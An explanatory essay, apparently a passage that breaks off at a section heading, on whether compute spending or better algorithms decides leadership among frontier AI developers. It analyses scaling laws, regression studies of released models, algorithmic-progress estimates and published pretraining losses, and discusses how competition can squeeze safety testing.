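# Whether capital or algorithms decide leadership in AI, and how competition affects safety

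## What leadership, capital and algorithmic progress mean

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. People in the field call these models and their makers the frontier. The models are neural networks that learn by predicting very large amounts of text and then practise on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure a training run's compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run performs.

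Suppose two developers are competing to build the best model. One has ten times as much compute, while the other has a training method that needs only a third of the operations to reach the same result. Who ends up ahead, and for how long? The tenfold gap is realistic. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined.

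Some people think the lead in AI goes to whoever can keep spending the most on compute, while others think it goes to whoever finds better methods. The dispute matters to investors and also for safety, because a developer that fears losing its place has a reason to spend less time checking its models.

### How to tell who leads

Leadership means having the most capable model at a given date. Nobody can observe capability directly, so analysts rely on stand-ins, and these disagree.

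The most common measure of leadership is an index built from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software-engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. Someone buying a model to write code would have named a different leader from someone buying one for mathematics.

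Another measure of leadership is lag, the number of months rivals need to match what the leader could do. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) small enough to run on a personal computer make frontier capabilities widely available in less than a year. Lag is easy to understand, but it is only as reliable as the benchmarks used to measure it. Developers of small models also sometimes tune them to do well on particular tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

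Revenue is a poorer guide. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and Anthropic took in $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, but few people would conclude that OpenAI's models were nearly three times as good. Anthropic then took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue depends on what a company sells, to whom, and whether it has enough chips to meet demand. It still matters to the contest because it pays for the next model.

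### Where the money goes

Capital, in this debate, is money that a developer can keep spending, mostly on compute. Spending figures show that developers use much of this compute for work other than a single giant training run.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers' spending on research compute with the probable cost of training the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for smaller experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. These figures are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume chip prices and how efficiently the chips ran. They also measured spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations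 is probably higher.

Developers also need compute to run finished models for customers, which is called inference. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that inference took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion of the nearly $9 billion total went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

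Much of the rest goes to staff and data. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Besides text collected from the web, data now includes text written by other models, as well as "environments", practice settings in which a model attempts a task and receives a grade. Ho writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

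Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel two reasons for not putting all compute into training (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026)). He said that a company with no customers could not raise money or buy next year's compute, and that extra training compute yields less and less improvement.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

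A scaling law is a regular relationship between the compute a developer puts into training and how well the model performs. In its simplest form it is a power law:

L = a × C⁻ᵇ

Here L is the model's error when it predicts text it has not seen (the "loss"), C is training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 10⁻ᵇ. If b = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. A company that raised training from 50% to 70% of its compute would have 1.4 times as much for training, but its error would fall by less than 2%, which illustrates Amodei's point about diminishing returns.

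Scaling laws appeal to businesses because they make the result of a large training run roughly predictable before anyone pays for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The report cautions that scaling laws are observed regularities that may fail beyond the tested range, and that they predict technical scores, not usefulness. It gives the example of GPT-4.5, which improved about as much as scaling laws implied but was still discontinued by OpenAI.

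*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that error falls as a power of compute, from a strong version, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as error falls. Experiments can refute the weak version, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nothing could refute the strong one because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Forecasts about who will lead tend to rely on something close to the strong version while citing evidence for the weak one.

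Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether the saving comes from a better network design, training recipe or data. If an innovation lets a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the compute actually used, so a developer with 10 times the compute and a 3-fold gain has 30 times the effective compute.

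On paper, the richer developer in the opening example still leads. The poorer developer has one unit of compute and the better method, so its effective compute is 3. The richer one, still using the old method, has 10, which is 3.3 times as much. The poorer developer's method would have to give a tenfold gain, rather than a threefold one, for it to draw level. If effective compute were growing tenfold a year across the industry, a 3.3-fold gap would equal about six months of progress. If the richer developer also learned the method, its effective compute would rise to 30 and its lead would return to a full year.

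The calculation assumes that a method gives the same gain at every scale, but some innovations help more in larger training runs. It also requires a rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

### The spending account

In his classic short essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a wide margin. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Methods that exploit computation also won in Go, some twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton attributed this pattern to the continually falling price of computation. In his view, built-in human knowledge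 helps for a few years, until researchers have so much more compute that it gets in the way.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" compares kinds of method over decades, not rich and poor companies in the same year. People often cite it as proof that the biggest spender wins, but it doesn't quite show that. Falling computing prices help every developer, and the essay's winners, search and learning, are themselves methods. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, describes him as unconvinced by large language models.

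Amodei told Patel that he still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute", which says that clever techniques matter little and only a few things count. His list is raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items about keeping the calculation numerically stable. He reports that reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, shows the same steady returns as the earlier stage of predicting text. Patel objected that no public scaling law exists for reinforcement learning. Some of the items on Amodei's list, such as data quality and the choice of objective, are also things that people who emphasize algorithms would count as algorithmic progress.

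Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in a 2026 interview that a company with a better model earns more from each chip, so it can outbid others for new chips and use them to train a still better model (Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*). He put the cost of a megawatt of computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic's revenue from one at as much as $50 million. He forecast that by the end of 2027 half of the world's newly added AI compute would go to OpenAI and Anthropic. This forecast depends on customers continuing to pay a large premium for the best model.

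Ho, an outside observer, reaches the milder conclusion that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up for having a tenth as much compute. He adds that the evidence is limited and that a large breakthrough could overturn this conclusion.

### The algorithm account

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made the best-known case for methods in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because scaling up a known recipe improved the results. But the data for that recipe is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He concludes that the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

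Sutskever argues from history that testing great ideas has taken little compute. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. He also argues that his rivals' budgets look larger than they are, because so much of the money goes to serving customers and to product features. But he concedes that more compute helps in building the very best system, and that it becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm. He clarified after the interview that scaling will keep producing improvements, though something important will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

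Sara Hooker, formerly vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, goes further and argues in "On the Slow Death of Scaling" that small models with better training can beat much larger ones. Hooker had asked whether bigger is always better in an earlier essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The blog post *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* repeats some of the later paper's comparisons, in which Llama-3 8B (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon 180B and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM (176 billion). It also reports Hooker's criticism that scaling laws reliably predict only the error on unseen text, while results on real tasks are much less regular.

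The small models in these comparisons are newer than the ones they beat, so the comparisons show that methods improve with time, but not that a poor developer can overtake a rich one with access to the same new methods. Parameter count also isn't the same as training compute, since a developer can train a small model for much longer.

Better evidence comes from comparing frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by putting more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, released within months of OpenAI's o1, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, though Ho calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. That is our tenfold gap in compute. R1 still nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks, but DeepSeek was following an approach that OpenAI had already shown to work.

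Each of these people has a financial interest in the answer, though their arguments may still be right. Amodei's company has to persuade investors to pay for enormous amounts of compute. Sutskever has raised $3 billion to do research on a smaller budget than his rivals'. Hooker raised $50 million for a start-up that Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, described as a bet against ever-larger models.

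### Why the accounts are hard to separate

Finding better algorithms takes compute. If most research compute goes to experiments, a tenfold advantage in compute is also, to some extent, an advantage in finding algorithms. Dwarkesh Patel told Sutskever that the transformer took few chips to invent, but people adopted it because it kept working at larger and larger scales, and someone had to pay for those tests. He asked how a company with 50 ideas and little compute would know which one is the next transformer. Sutskever replied that his company had enough compute to convince itself. Ho points out that Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The benefit of more compute also depends on methods. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, argues that getting a better model from a bigger run takes a lot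 of careful engineering.

Money also pays for researchers and data. Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of what analysts call algorithmic progress. If so, much of that progress is bought with capital.

Methods also spread quickly, because researchers change employers, talk, publish, and rebuild what they know to be possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Rivals can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Copying helps followers catch up but not pass the leader, and rich developers copy too. Once everyone has adopted a method, it gives nobody a lead, and compute is the remaining difference. This seems to me the strongest argument that capital decides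 leadership, but it holds only as long as methods spread faster than compute.

To separate the effect of capital from that of algorithms, an analyst would have to compare models trained with the same compute at about the same date and see how much their performance still depends on who built them.

### Why a close contest might cost safety

Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to behave as intended, and monitoring it in use. All of this takes time, staff and compute that could go into the next model. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen safeguards. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the inference being monitored, according to The Rundown AI.

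Delaying a release can reduce a developer's sales and, because revenue helps pay for compute, leave it with less compute for its next model. Dylan Patel argues that when OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models unreleased, competing models catch up with the ones on sale, the two companies' revenue per chip stalls, and they lose some of their ability to outbid others for compute.

Companies also buy compute long before they know what they will earn. Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that its annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions to cover this. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that a company that bought compute based on the most optimistic forecast could go bankrupt if growth came a year late. Safety teams that ask for another month of tests are asking companies that face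 this financial risk.

Sutskever described market competition as a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, and gave this as a reason for his company to stay out of it and release nothing until it is ready. He also gave the opposing argument, that people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it, so releasing early is not always careless.

The pressure to shorten safety tests depends partly on why a developer leads. A developer that leads because it owns ten times as many chips as its rivals still owns them after a two-week pause for testing, while one that leads through a method its rivals will copy in seven months loses about a fifteenth of its advantage. Neither loss is large. But when the top two models are two points apart on an index, a few weeks may be enough to change which company is first, and the temptation to shorten the tests is likely to be greatest then.

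## Statistical studies of released models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), by three researchers at MIT, uses public data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of each model's test score came from its training compute, its release date, and the company that built it. The paper calls the company's part "secret sauce", which could be better data, a better training recipe, a stronger model to learn from, or good engineering.

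### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and are corrected for lucky guesses. Mertens and colleagues estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

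They then fit this equation to all 809 models:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, which keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100%. The period effect δ covers progress that all developers share, and the company effect ν covers whatever a developer does better or worse than others. The model effect ε covers the rest, including fine-tuning choices, specialisation, luck and any mistakes in the data.

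Mertens and colleagues estimate that ten times as much compute adds 0.789 (β) to the log-odds. This would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%.

The other effects become easier to read as amounts of compute. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds. An effect of size e therefore does the same work as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(e / 0.789)

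M is the compute-equivalent gain. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692 relative to October 2022 to September 2023. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10 to the power 0.877 is 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in the last period to reach the same score. The same calculation gives a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek, whose company effect is 0.282 relative to small developers.

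In these data, all the shared progress behind the 7.5-fold figure came between the first period and the second. The effect for the middle period (October 2023 to June 2024) is 0.702, slightly higher than for the last. Among the ten major developers alone, the effect for the last period is only 0.307, a factor of about 2.2, with a standard error of 0.230, so it might be zero. Some of the progress that appears shared may be small developers learning what the large ones already knew.

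Mertens and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. They use a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages the extra variation each explains. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, the company effect 14%, and the model effect 47%. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%.

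That leftover is large even inside a single company. After allowing for company and date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On the MATH Level 5 benchmark, the gap is 186-fold. Both gaps are far wider than the tenfold difference in compute between the rich and the poor developer in the opening example. But the leftover also includes models built for other purposes and models whose compute was misjudged, so these gaps are not purely differences in skill.

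### At the frontier and below it

Compute matters most among the top scorers. The best model in the first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP. They calculate that compute's share of the top score rose from 77% to 88%.

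The growth figures are easier to interpret than the shares, because a share of one model's score depends on the amount of compute one starts counting from, while the change between two models doesn't. The top score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9 (3.7 tenfold increases at 0.789 each), shared progress added 0.7, and the move from Meta to OpenAI added 0.3. The model effect subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than other OpenAI models, while Llama 2 70B did well for a Meta model.

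Below the frontier, methods matter much more. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%. The first was Google's Flan UL2, which scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less. Company effects and shared progress contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

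These results change little under other specifications. Mertens and colleagues found similar company effects when they tried differently shaped curves in place of the log-odds, quarterly time effects, and smooth time trends. On the mathematics benchmark, compute's share of the top score fell from 75% to 73%, but compute remained the largest factor.

### From growth to leadership

Mertens and colleagues conclude that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals, and that developers without such access will probably fall behind. *3 Questions* (2026), a news item from MIT FutureTech, the research group that did the study, restates this conclusion as a claim that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier.

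The claim about falling behind has good support. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in under two years. Shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, and the largest company effect to a 61-fold increase. A developer that had both but never increased its compute would have gained the equivalent of about 460-fold, too little to stay at the frontier with methods of the kind in these data.

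The claim about dominance doesn't follow from the frontier figures, because they break down one model's score and its growth over time, while leadership is a gap between rivals at one date. If two companies each multiplied their compute by 5,000 over the period, compute would explain all the growth in both companies' scores but none of the difference between them, and the company with better methods or better luck would lead. An 88% share for compute is equally compatible with a contest that the biggest spender always wins and one where all the top companies spend about the same.

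A frontier trend also combines models from different companies, so one company's acceleration can look like the whole field's. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that when the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, the change came from an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025.

The company effects do compare rivals, and the table below converts some of these effects into compute, with small developers as the baseline. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated as if the slope of 0.789 were exact, so the real uncertainty is wider.

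| Company | Company effect (standard error) | Equivalent compute factor | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | 61 | 41 to 92 |

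The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are close together. OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic is 0.065, which is worth about 1.2 times the compute, but the standard errors of the estimates are ten times larger than that advantage. Mertens and colleagues don't publish a standard error for the difference. That error could be smaller, because a mistake in the slope would shift both companies' estimates in the same direction. Even so, we can't tell from these data which of the three has the best methods.

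Another problem is that Mertens and colleagues use compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for leading proprietary models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have disclosed little about their models. An error in a company's compute figures directly changes its estimated company effect. If the estimate for OpenAI were off by 20% relative to Anthropic's, the gap between their company effects could disappear or double.

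The compute figure for GPT-4.5 looks too high to me. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He thought a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, and that tying up so many for months would have been "pretty irresponsible". The regression assigns GPT-4.5 four times as much compute as that run. If the true figure were a tenth of the regression's, compute at the frontier would have grown 500-fold, and its contribution to the top score would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. Compute would still be the largest factor, but GPT-4.5 would no longer look so inefficient, which suggests that part of the −1.3 comes from an error in the data.

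The slope of 0.789 is an average over models of very different sizes. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median size, the slope is 1.096 for the smaller half and 0.467 for the larger half. At the lower slope, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to 61%, and the 5,000-fold growth in compute contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5. The larger half contains only 61 models, so its slope is uncertain, but these are the models that matter for leadership. A flatter slope also means that it takes more compute to match a given advantage in methods. At 0.467, the gap of 0.114 between OpenAI and Anthropic in that sample is equivalent to about 1.8 times the compute.

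Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest company effects in the table, yet neither built the top-scoring model in either period. This fits the finding that company methods help mainly with small, efficient models. The pattern may also come from how analysts count compute. When a developer distils a small model from a larger one, analysts usually count only the small model's training, as Ho notes for Epoch AI. He mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Part of a company's apparent efficiency could therefore come from compute that it or another developer used earlier to train a teacher model.

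### What the data leave out

Mertens and colleagues exclude ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they have no data on how much compute these models use while reasoning. Adding the ten back left the split of variation unchanged and made frontier progress depend less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Ten models among more than 800 could hardly have moved the split. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that within a few months, with the rise of reasoning models, developers used more reinforcement learning, used more compute to run models, and had them produce long chains of reasoning. Progress sped up on most of Epoch AI's measures around then, but not on a coding index that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

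The data end in March 2025 with GPT-4.5 on top, which favors the spending explanation. Josh You believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 then used less compute than GPT-4.5, and Anthropic has gone further in the same direction. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese news site IT之家. That is under a fortieth of what the regression assigns to GPT-4.5. The comparison is crude because the GPT-4.5 figure is probably inflated and "most Claude models" includes the small ones. Still, the 2025 regression would have predicted that the best models of 2026 needed much more compute than GPT-4.5.

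### How fast methods improve

How long a tenfold compute gap lasts depends on how quickly methods cut the compute needed for a given result. Until recently, most people quoted the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published by Epoch AI in 2024 and written by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues. They studied 231 models, measuring each by its error in predicting text, and found that the training compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), an almost threefold reduction each year.

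Ho and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to attribute 60% to 95% of the gains to more compute and data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. The later MIT result agrees, but the two studies aren't fully independent because Neil Thompson is an author of both. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and that the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, were equivalent to 8 to 16 months. They warned that the contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because the two had improved together.

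The economist Parker Whitfill found a more serious problem, which is that Ho and colleagues had assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Ho now calls this assumption "clearly false". Developers with better methods may also do the largest training runs, perhaps because investors give them more money. In that case, some of the effect of their better methods would be wrongly attributed to compute. Whitfill argued that the bias could go in either direction, and that the true rate of progress might be as much as 9 times slower than the published one. Ho describes this as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

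The MIT regression partly addresses Whitfill's objection because it gives each company its own effect, but that effect is constant over the whole period. If a company's methods improve faster than its rivals' while it is also buying more compute, the regression can still attribute the effect of one to the other.

Another objection is that some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning they help more in larger training runs. If developers had switched to the transformer in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their training runs, the method used by Ho and colleagues would still show algorithmic progress through 2025, because the transformer's advantage over the older design grows with scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses this example, and training experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, to argue that the 8-month halving is mostly an artefact. Its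 guess is that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. A self-described non-expert wrote the essay quickly, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure.

Mertens and colleagues ran a similar check. If newer methods favour large runs, the slope on compute should rise over time. In their data it rose from 0.64 to 0.77 to 0.80, but the increases are smaller than their standard errors, so the evidence is inconclusive.

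Studies of how quickly others can catch up give much higher estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and takes the slope as the rate of progress. The median rate across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average with subjective weights is about 60-fold. The paper's overall forecast for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

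Lines fitted through so few points can give absurd answers. Ho mentions one that implies 30,000-fold progress a year. Another comes from GPT-5, which appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. OpenAI was more efficient than xAI that month, and this calculation wrongly counts that difference between companies as a change over time.

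The MIT data can show why the estimates differ, because a single dataset produces slow, medium and fast rates depending on the question.

| Source | What it tracks | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Typical model, by error in predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | About 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | Typical model on MMLU-Pro | About 3.5-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | Smallest model scoring at least 15% | At least 5-fold |
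| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | Smallest model scoring at least 15% | At least 36-fold |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 16-fold to 60-fold |

I calculated the MIT study's yearly rates from its totals. For the shared-progress figure, I spread the 7.5-fold gain over the 19 months between the midpoints of the first and last periods. For the "at least" figures, I spread the reductions over the full two and a half years of data.

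The first two rows describe a typical developer. The others describe whichever developer was most efficient at each date, so they combine shared progress with the best company's methods, luck with a particular model and often some distillation. They also start from a capability that somebody has already reached, and matching it is easier than reaching it first. The MIRI estimate includes gains from the later stages of training as well, which Ho and colleagues left out. Much of the gain comes from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small-scale experiments that better data gave a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, compared with 3.7-fold from better model recipes.

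So a follower should use the fast rate and a leader the slow one. If the compute needed for today's best result falls 16-fold in a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reproduce that result in about ten months. By then the leader will have advanced further, and the follower will still have only a tenth of the leader's compute for the next advance. Ho's best guess for overall progress is now about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though he says this guess could easily change.

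### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Outsiders had not previously had these figures. Pretraining is the text-prediction stage, and the loss is the L in the scaling law. Pachocki measures it as log-perplexity, where lower is better, on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models did not see in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was on average as unsure of the next token as somebody choosing between 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the newer model.

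*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of the effective compute these falls required. With the illustrative exponent b = 0.05, a fall from 0.90 to 0.878 in a year requires about 1.6 times the effective compute, and a fall from 0.88 to 0.724 requires about 50 times. These multiples depend on b, which OpenAI hasn't published, but for any b, effective compute must have grown about eight times faster than before, measured in tenfold increases per year. This calculation assumes that the loss could reach zero. Pachocki points out that it can't, because some of the text is unpredictable, and nobody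 knows what the lowest possible loss is. With a floor above zero, the recent falls would need even more effective compute.

OpenAI probably didn't just buy that much more compute. Josh You considers a tenfold yearly increase in a company's computing capacity unrealistic and a fivefold one ambitious. Either OpenAI's methods improved a lot, or it moved compute to pretraining from other uses. The loss alone isn't enough to tell which happened, and OpenAI published the losses without the compute used for each model.

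OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work, although it says AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a more specific explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. It solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of stored methods and spare compute at once, so the fast fall is a one-time catch-up that should slow when these run out. I find this more convincing than a sudden jump in the quality of research, but the data cover less than a year since the break, and a few more models would help to decide between the two explanations.

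Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, before the 2026 break. The company's models still got much better, so nearly all of that progress must have come from later training and reasoning. Mowshowitz also gives reasons for caution about the graph. OpenAI's test set is small, and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The tokenization change came in 2024, so it can't explain the break.

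Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and published the company's own loss curve. He stresses that pretraining loss doesn't register reinforcement learning at all. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the figures that IT之家 reports from his post make this very clear:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
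|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Extra pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's. o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. This favors the new method over a bigger pretraining run, but it doesn't show that capital matters less, since reinforcement learning also takes compute and reasoning models use more of it every time they answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 across versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 with almost the same loss.

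80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that extra compute wasn't the reason. METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for this. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic is instead getting the boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got in 2024.

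Losses from different companies usually can't be compared, because each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Microsoft is an exception because it has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokens. It reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So Microsoft can pretrain a model about as good as one that OpenAI released earlier in the year. To know whether it did this with better methods or with more money, we would also need to know how much compute was used to train each model.

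## Training experiments and tests of AI-run research

Released models differ in many ways at once, and outsiders have to estimate how much compute went into most of them. Researchers who train their own models know exactly how much compute they used and can change one thing at a time. But they can rarely afford to train large models, so they have to extrapolate from small ones to frontier models.

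### Changing one component at a time

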